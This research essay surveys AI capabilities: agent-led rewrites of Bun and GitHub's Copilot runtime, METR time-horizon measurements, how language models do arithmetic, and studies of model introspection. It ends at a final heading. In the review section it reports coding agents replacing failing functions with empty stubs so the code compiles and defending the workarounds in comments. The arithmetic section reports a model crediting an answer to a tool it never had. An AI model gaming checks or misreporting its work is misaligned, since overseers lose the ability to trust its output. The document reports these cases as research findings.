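GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was slower and more cautious. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's own account of how it produced 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the work. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old code piece by piece through 128 pull requests while still releasing new versions. Toub ran several agents in parallel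 here too. For one component, 15 agent sessions worked on separate copies of the code, according to *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026).

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections to other software. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports Toub's estimate that the project took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his time.

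| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | Over 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's part | Supervision for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of work |
| Lead engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
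| Implied speedup in calendar time | About 33 times | About 4 to 7 times |

The implied speedups are much weaker evidence than the other figures because they depend on the engineers' guesses about projects that nobody carried out. GitHub's project took about nine times as long, though the token costs were similar. The programs and the models differed, but a good part of the gap is probably because GitHub reviewed and released the new code in stages, while Sumner replaced everything at once.

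Agents also saved much less money than time. Assuming a round $250,000 a year per engineer, three engineers would have cost an employer $750,000 for the year. The Bun port was about 33 times faster but, on that assumption, only four or five times cheaper, before counting Sumner's own time. He adds that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs one at a time, not to spend a year rewriting it.

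### Why these projects flatter the machine

Porting an existing program suits an agent unusually well, because the old program already determines what the new one should do. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, which let them run the same tests on both versions. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Engineer's Codex contrasts porting with building something new, where designers often discover what they want only by trial and error, and no test can determine whether a feature should exist.

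Despite so many checks, the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent translated a line that both updated a list and checked the result. Rust omits this kind of check from the version that users receive, omitting the update too, so a page-reloading feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which lowered a limit on file names enough for real projects to hit it.

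Preparing the port for release took longer than writing it. Almost eight weeks after Sumner merged the code, Bun 1.4.0 was still available only as a preview, though Anthropic had been using the new code in its own programming tool since June. During those weeks, the team completed 11 rounds of AI-run security review and set up continuous automated searches for bugs. Sumner expects the code to be about as easy to maintain as before, because the Rust follows the original Zig so closely that anyone who understood the Zig can understand the Rust, but this reason doesn't apply when an agent designs a new program.

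### How long a task models can finish

METR tries to measure progress across many tasks with its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. For the original version, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took them between a couple of seconds and eight hours. It then gave the tasks to models and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds is

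1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Reliable performance stops much earlier. With a horizon of 27 hours and *β* set to 1 for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 90% of the time on tasks of three hours.

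Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, which *METR time horizons now 10x/year* converts to a factor of 3.3 a year.

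Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the older set of tasks contained few long ones and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. The tasks changed between the estimate of 12 hours in early 2026 and the estimate of 27 hours in November, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress slowed.

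A pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports the same distinction. After allowing for uncertainty in the human times, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But an error as large as the usual difference between one human tester and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

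A rising time horizon shows that models can do longer jobs without human help. People often misread it as a measure of speed, but a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or that it finishes sooner than a person would. If an operator moved the same model to hardware that ran 14 times faster, it would finish its tasks sooner and its horizon would stay the same. Speed is a separate measurement, and the two rewrites give only a rough idea of it.

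METR's human testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so a model can match METR's testers and still save that person very little time.

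### Trials with working developers

METR found just that in a randomised trial in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. With AI they took 19% longer, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* sets beside the rapid growth in horizons. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Engineers' own impressions of a speedup, including the estimates for Bun and GitHub, therefore deserve some caution.

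METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer tools, which suggested a speedup rather than a slowdown. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI likely helped most on those tasks.

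Better tools most likely explain the change between the trials, though the missing tasks make the second result hard to interpret. The contrast with the Bun port has more to do with the type of work. Sumner could divide his job among 64 agents because it consisted of 1,448 files that needed similar treatment. A developer fixing one fault in a familiar program has little to divide, and explaining the problem to a model and checking its answer can easily take more time than the model saves. Both trials also used tools well behind those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents would do on the same tasks.

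### Review, unclear goals and cheating

As agents write more code, people have more of it to check. In May 2025, Microsoft began testing an AI agent on .NET, a very large and heavily used body of software. Over ten months, the agent submitted 878 pull requests and the team merged 535, according to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*. The success rate was about 85% for removing or tidying code and 55% for making it run faster. Good written instructions about the project raised the overall rate from 42% to about 71%. By the end, review had replaced writing as the bottleneck.

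Reviewers often have good reasons to reject changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken project conventions. Tests usually check only what a program does, not whether the next person can understand and extend it. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that some of the constraints on old programs aren't in the code, since other teams may depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Unsupervised agents working on such programs can produce code that works but has the wrong design.

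Agents can also satisfy the wording of a goal without doing the intended work. When Sumner asked them to make every part of Bun compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The fix was easy because he was watching and because an empty function later fails its tests. An agent that writes its own tests is harder to catch, because if it misunderstands what the program should do, its tests may confirm the mistake. Tests made up about two thirds of the lines that the .NET agent added.

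Models do worst when nobody can state the goal precisely. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. But designing an evaluation is much closer to a researcher's work than translating a program that comes with a million ready-made checks.

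As models get cheaper, human supervision will make up a larger share of the cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the token bill for a port like Bun's would fall from $165,000 to about $10,000 in two years. If nothing else changed, an engineer would still have to supervise the port for 11 days.

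## Exact arithmetic and numerical precision

Language models can get long sums wrong, even though the chips that run them do little besides multiply and add. An ordinary processor can multiply whole numbers billions of times a second without error. But *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, found that most of the leading models it tested made a noticeable number of mistakes when adding two 20-digit numbers, which a careful child can do on paper. AI has nevertheless gone far beyond school mathematics. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that it has produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

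### Why a model can't use its chip's arithmetic

When a user asks a model for 47 × 36, the chip multiplies activations by weights to score every possible token. It never receives an instruction to multiply 47 by 36. The model answers 1,692 only if training has produced weights that give those digits the highest scores.

Numbers also reach the model in an awkward form. GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The middle group stands for 45,600, but if the number had one more digit at the end, it would stand for 456,000. The model processes the middle group before it reaches the end of the number, so it doesn't yet have the information to determine the group's value.

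Models then write the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 77778 + 22222 = 100000, the first digit of the sum depends on the last digits of both numbers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as this one.

The third obstacle is the fixed number of layers. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports on a six-layer model that added two numbers almost perfectly but got long multiplications wrong, because the last step required adding as many as nine numbers in a single forward pass. Even a single column can require most of a network's layers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a 24-layer model to do one column of pencil-and-paper arithmetic per forward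 pass, and the right digit typically became the leading candidate only at layer 19 or 20. With written reasoning, a model can record one column's result and start the next column with a fresh pass.

### How models add

Interpretability researchers have partly worked out how language models do arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix tracks its size, while its position around the coil works like a position on a clock face. On a clock with ten hours, moving 5 hours on from 7 gives 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining such rotations.

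For longer sums, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a mechanism that also explains the mistakes. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136:

1. The model adds the digits in the hundreds column: 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.
2. It estimates how much is coming from the right. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, which contribute 1.4 and 0.11, or 1.51 in all.
3. It rounds the estimate down to a whole carry of 1.
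4. It adds the carry to the column and writes 6. The full answer is 651.

The second step is approximate, which can make the answer wrong. An error of 0.03 makes no difference to an estimate of 1.51, but it turns 0.98 into 1.01, so the model carries a 1 that it shouldn't, and that digit of the answer is off by one.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the column total and the carry from the activations in the last layer. Errors were concentrated where the true value was close to a whole number. The classifiers could often recover the correct digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one, and a procedure that checked the two signals against each other corrected many of the mistakes. This is good evidence about how one small model adds without written steps, but other models may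 add differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A review of the paper describes a part of the network that works like an entry in a memorised table. It responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5.

Multiplication doesn't fit the carrying account well. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 products and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer, which left no room for working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. That pattern would make sense if the model tracked the product's approximate size and its position in several repeating cycles, one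 of which alternated between odd and even tens digits. But models from other families didn't tend to get odd or even right when they got the tens digit wrong.

### What the tests found

Bie and colleagues wrote 100 addition problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked seven AI systems for "just the answer". They counted a response as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it. As the problems got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though the decline wasn't always smooth.

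Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted a number by three digits, the length of its number tokens, while Gemini, whose tokens hold one digit each, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no short group of digits at the end.

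In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, these are exactly the cases where the estimate lies within 0.1 of the threshold. So two teams found the same weak point, one from the written answers of large models and the other from the activations of a small one.

Newer models do far better. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten models sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems of each length. Most of them could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning, but had no tools. These are some of the results:

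| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (60) | 300-digit sums (20) | 1,000-digit sums (20) | Products (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The top three models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or on any product. A run of 180 correct answers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%, so it doesn't establish that the models are exact. Most of Gemini 4 Argon's failures came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every problem, but their wrong answers looked just like their right ones.

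*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, is consistent with this. It poses seven multiplications five times each, the hardest of them nine digits by nine. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. A year earlier no model was credited with solving the hardest problem, but a correct answer could have been marked wrong. The expected answer came from JavaScript, which rounds whole numbers of that size to a multiple of 16. The true product ends in 269, and the nearest number that JavaScript can store ends in 264.

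These scores seem to conflict with *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), but its results come from a different kind of test. Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with no written steps. It got under 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network did get about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never most of those in the middle, which depend on more pairs of digits and on the carries from the right.

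Bai and colleagues then made one change, training the network to also predict a running total for each column (that column's products plus the carry). The same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. Another method, which first showed the network written steps and then gradually removed them, reached 100%. They found that the first layer of this second network multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier token positions, where the second layer could collect the relevant ones.

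The network was therefore large enough to hold a working method, but ordinary training failed to find it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to writing numbers in a single line. It reports that a network with just 321 parameters is enough when the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid.

The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* presents the result as an explanation of why "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. That no longer describes the leading models of 2026 when they can write out their working. The main tests differ in their models, in their problems and in whether they allowed written reasoning:

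| Test | Models | Problems | Written reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Tiny, trained only for this | Products, 4 × 4 digits | None | Under 1%, or 99% with running totals in training |
| Bolton and colleagues | Small | Products, up to 3 × 4 digits | None | 25–61% |
| Bie and colleagues | Mostly leading models of 2025 | Sums, 1–100 digits | Prompt asked for just the answer | Falls with length |
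| *LLM Mental Math* | Three leading models of 2026 | Products, up to 9 × 9 digits | Allowed | 100% |
| Mohsenvand | Three leading models of late 2026 | Products, up to 20 × 20 digits | Allowed, at a high setting | 100% |

Written reasoning probably explains much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but the models at the bottom are also larger and newer, and no test here separates these effects. Reasoning doesn't help every model. The smallest one in Mohsenvand's comparison answered 23 problems without it and three with it, because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

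Misreading the numbers explains little of AI models' failure at multiplication. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplication problems as text, images and speech. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where their accuracy at multiplying them fell close to zero.

High average scores can also hide unexpected failures. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposed measuring the largest range of problems that a model solves without any mistakes. GPT-5.2 did badly by that standard because it couldn't reliably tell whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. A calculator has no such failures within its range, and early writers had this reliability in mind when they listed exact calculation as an advantage.

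### How small errors add up

If each step of a calculation succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *r*^*n*. Very reliable steps can still give an unreliable result:

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
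| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have the same chance of success, a job ten times as long needs steps that fail a tenth as often. The longest sums in Mohsenvand's test give a rough estimate of how reliable the best models are. GPT-6.1 Sol added 40 pairs of numbers, with 26,000 columns in all, and got three answers wrong. If each wrong answer began with a single slip, the model slipped about once in 8,700 columns, so it was roughly 99.99% reliable per column. That is more reliable than most people are with pencil and paper, but far less reliable than a processor.

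The formula assumes that slips are independent and that nobody corrects them. Bie and colleagues tested the first assumption on problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. The number of carries a model got right before its first mistake was close to what independent coin flips would give, though several models did better on the last carry.

The second assumption is often false, because a model can check its work. If checking catches nine in ten errors, a model with 99.9% reliability per step performs like one with 99.99%, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But this works only if the check doesn't tend to repeat the original errors, and a model that misreads a number once may well misread it again.

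Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by limiting the input to each step. It uses the smallest model in the comparison, with a small trained addition. At each step the model receives an image of just three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the next digit and carry. Separate software moves the view along and records the results. Only 2,446 views are possible, so Mohsenvand tested them all. Calculations of any length repeat these same steps, so a model that passes every test will never get a digit wrong, provided the surrounding software works. No finite test can guarantee this for ordinary written reasoning, where each step can also depend on everything the model wrote before.

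The system answered all 220 problems correctly, but it is very slow. On a laptop, it takes a median of seven seconds to do a division to ten decimal places, which the laptop's processor could do directly in far less than a millionth of a second. Because outside software decides which step comes next, the exact results come from the network and that software together, not from the network alone.

### Calculators, code and proof checkers

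The usual solution is tool use, in which the model writes a short program and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Python's whole numbers can be as long as memory allows, so it can add 1,000-digit numbers exactly and almost instantly.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested whether this helps because the model writes code or because a computer runs it. On 40 kinds of task, models that wrote code and had a computer run it beat models that reasoned in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When a model wrote the code but worked out the result itself, the gain was 0.15 points, too small to mean anything. The whole advantage therefore came from having a computer run the code.

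*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) found an even larger effect on arithmetic problems. Models got 38% right with written reasoning, 95.0% with Python and 94.6% with Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. In the larger models, few of the errors made with Python or Lean came from code that failed to run.

Lean is also a proof checker. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed logical rules, so it makes proofs reliable much as a calculator makes arithmetic reliable. A model can write a long proof that may contain errors, check it with Lean, and try again until one passes. Compounding errors then affect how many attempts the model needs, but not whether the accepted proof is valid.

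Even so, a proof checker can't verify that someone has stated the right theorem. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that passing all the views makes the system exact, but Lean did not check the proof's assumption that the surrounding software shows the model only those views and carries out the school methods correctly.

Calculations with tools fail in similar ways. The version of Gemini with code execution still got some sums wrong, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and then put the wrong number into a program as a fixed value. The program calculates correctly from that number, so its output doesn't reveal the mistake.

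A wrong formula also gives a wrong result, even when the arithmetic is exact. Mohsenvand trained another version of the small model to pass calculations to the exact system during a conversation, and that version set up about 7% of word problems wrongly. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested nine general models by running the code they wrote. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 97.6%, with the highest score going to GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Exact arithmetic was equally available to every model, so the differences came from the formulas, the inputs and faulty code.

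In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) distinguishes knowing what a number means from carrying out a procedure on it. Some models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, perhaps because 11 is larger than 9. A calculator helps only with the procedure, and a model that is confident about such a comparison has no reason to call a tool. Ni warns that a misread decimal in a drug dose could kill someone.

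A model's output may also cite a check that never happened. In an earlier run of the mental arithmetic test, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, DeepSeek V3 calculated a product several ways and got different answers. It then attributed its final figure to "a reliable computational tool". It had no such tool, and the figure was wrong by 174 million.

### What is left when people have calculators too

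Exact arithmetic doesn't give language models an advantage over people, because the models need tools such as calculators, Python and Lean to do it, and people can use the same tools. AI research has also never depended on mental arithmetic, since computers already do every calculation in a training run.

Checking arithmetic is still cheaper for a model than for a person. Suppose a request to a calculator takes 50 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, the request costs a quarter of a cent, and it takes about one second to generate at around 54 tokens a second. An engineer on $250,000 a year might need ten seconds to type in two long numbers, which costs the employer about 35 cents, or 140 times as much. This rough estimate leaves out the price of the text that the model has to read, which can be much more than the price of the request in a long session.

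The gap also shrinks when there is a lot to check, because a person can write one program that checks a million values. It is widest for small, one-off checks that aren't worth writing a program for, such as whether a percentage in a draft matches its table, whether the units in a formula agree, or whether two figures in a report add up to the stated total. People skip most of these checks, so researchers sometimes build on wrong numbers.

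Some results take much less work to check than to produce. Mohsenvand's system checks a solution to an equation by substituting it back into the equation. When he planted 200 wrong solutions, the checks rejected them all. He also corrupted one arithmetic result in each of 200 other runs. The checks rejected 185, and in the other 15 the corruption hadn't changed the answer. The checks can confirm the solutions the system finds, but they don't show whether it has missed any.

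Models also don't get bored, which matters more in advanced mathematics than in arithmetic. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that an AI solved one problem by a method that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. This stamina depends on a lot of expensive computing, according to the article, and it has limits, as Gemini 4 Argon's unfinished sums show.

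Models don't learn to check everything automatically. Mohsenvand found that a small model with four examples in its instructions used the exact system in only 81% of the cases that called for it, and in 99% after training. Larger commercial models may well do better, but they still have to be trained to check everything. Once a model has the habit, every copy has it too, whereas a laboratory has to persuade its staff one by one to check every number.

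This suggests that AI research would waste fewer experiments and produce more trustworthy results, but would not gain a calculating ability that researchers lack. The benefit is real but hard to measure, and none of these studies estimates how much time it saves.

### Why low precision is good enough

The multiplications inside a language model are approximate. A chip using a common 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but has to round many larger ones. A four-bit format has only 16 possible values. Operators choose these formats because they make models run faster.

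Models tolerate the rounding partly because each result inside them is a sum of thousands of products, and rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent, 10,000 of them add up to only about 100 times the typical error, while the sum itself can be far larger. Redundancy makes imprecise components usable in these networks, whereas Bostrom expected reliable, precise components to make a brain's redundancy unnecessary.

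The final choice of token also tolerates small errors, because it depends only on which score is highest. In Mohsenvand's system, the correct token scored at least 3.02 points higher than any other token on every view. To change the output, rounding would have to lower the correct token's score and raise another's by about 1.51 points each. In his tests of batched processing, no score moved by more than 1.09 points.

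Errors can also grow or shrink as they pass through a model's layers. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of several sizes after rounding their weights. In the smaller models, the middle layers kept amplifying the errors. The larger models introduced smaller errors and mostly passed them on unchanged or slightly reduced. The most capable models suffered least from rounding, which is the opposite of what one would expect if capability came from exact hardware.

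Numerical precision still matters when a task leaves no room for error. Rounding an early version of Mohsenvand's model to four bits moved some correct digits from 9.4 points ahead to 8.9 points behind, so the model wrote wrong digits where the 16-bit version wrote the right ones.

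## What models can report about their own internal states

A language model could learn about its own workings by reporting on its activations as it computes them, or by examining its weights and code from outside, as a researcher would. Yudkowsky's hope for better introspection was about the first method, reporting.

A model's description of its own internal states is weak evidence about them. Models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write fluently about an inner life whether or not the description matches anything inside them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this confabulation. They add that rewarding models for helpful answers can encourage it, because a made-up explanation may earn the reward if it is convincing.

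### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection rather than confabulation.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model gives a wrong account of how it added two numbers |
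| Grounding | The state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different one | A model correctly says that it is a transformer, the standard type of language model, because its training taught it to say so |
| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's written output | A model rereads its last few sentences, finds that they are all about bread, and reports a preoccupation with bread |
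| Metacognitive representation | The model internally represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that | Researchers stimulate neurons that favour the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

The "love" report meets the other three conditions: it is true, the state caused it, and the influence was internal. But the model had no representation of being in this state until it wrote the word. Lindsey did not test for such a representation directly. Instead, he asked questions that the concept alone wouldn't lead the model to answer correctly. For example, an impulse to write "bread" doesn't by itself make the model say "yes" when asked whether it detects anything unusual.

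### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment changes a model's activations while leaving its text alone:

1. Researchers ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers. They subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for bread.
2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that they will do so on some trials but not others.
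3. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and answers, software replaces its activations *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength of the injection.
4. Another model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

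*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. That rate came from a search over layers and strengths, so a typical injection does worse. The paper also reports that released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

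Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. The injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the model's reports. Random vectors needed about four times the strength of concept vectors, and even then the model detected only nine in 100.

The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 replies suggested introspection. He also warned that the model often adds details nobody can verify, such as how intense the thought feels.

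### From a disturbance to a report

Outside researchers can't inject anything into Claude, so they have studied models with freely available weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, detects an injected concept. Features are patterns in the model's activations that respond to particular content. Certain features early in the process, which the researchers call evidence carriers, respond to the injection and suppress a set of "gate" features in later layers. When they aren't suppressed, the gates push the model to answer "no". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these all act on the same gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network.

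Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division of labour in a stricter test, published in September. The model saw ten labelled words, and software injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and only its first token counted, so it couldn't infer anything from its own writing. Three small models chose the correct label on 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words, compared with 10% for guessing. But the test used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly reported an injection on 37% of the trials that had none.

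Zou and colleagues then searched among the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They found that a group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which word it picks. To test this, they mixed two runs, taking the middle heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different word. The model usually named the word indicated by the later heads. When the researchers reset the middle heads to their undisturbed values, the model mostly stopped reporting changes, even though the later heads still carried the location.

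If separate mechanisms detect a disturbance and identify it, a model should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. Lederman and Mahowald found that this happens often when they injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026). At its best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 54% of the trials with a usable answer, but it did not name the right concept on more than 14% at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%.

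The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common one. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about the concepts, so any trace remained only in the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens. With a plain question, the average probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model could access such stored results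 and summarising Lindsey's findings, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

The information was already in the network. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated each layer's activations into words, they found a strong signal for "yes" a few layers before the end, which the last two or three layers suppressed. But the document was not always the best prompt. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text of the same length worked best, and on Llama 3.3 70B the document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%.

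Macar and colleagues traced part of this reluctance to training. When developers teach models to refuse certain requests, the models also seem to learn to deny having thoughts. Removing the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

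| Test | Model | Task | Correct with an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detect and name | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Detect | 10.8%, or 63.8% without refusals | 0%, or 7.3% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detect | Up to 54% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detect and name | Up to 14% | 0 in 30 |
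| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Detect an earlier injection | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.2%, or 0.8% |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Pick one of ten words | 66% | 12% |

### The case that this is only an alarm

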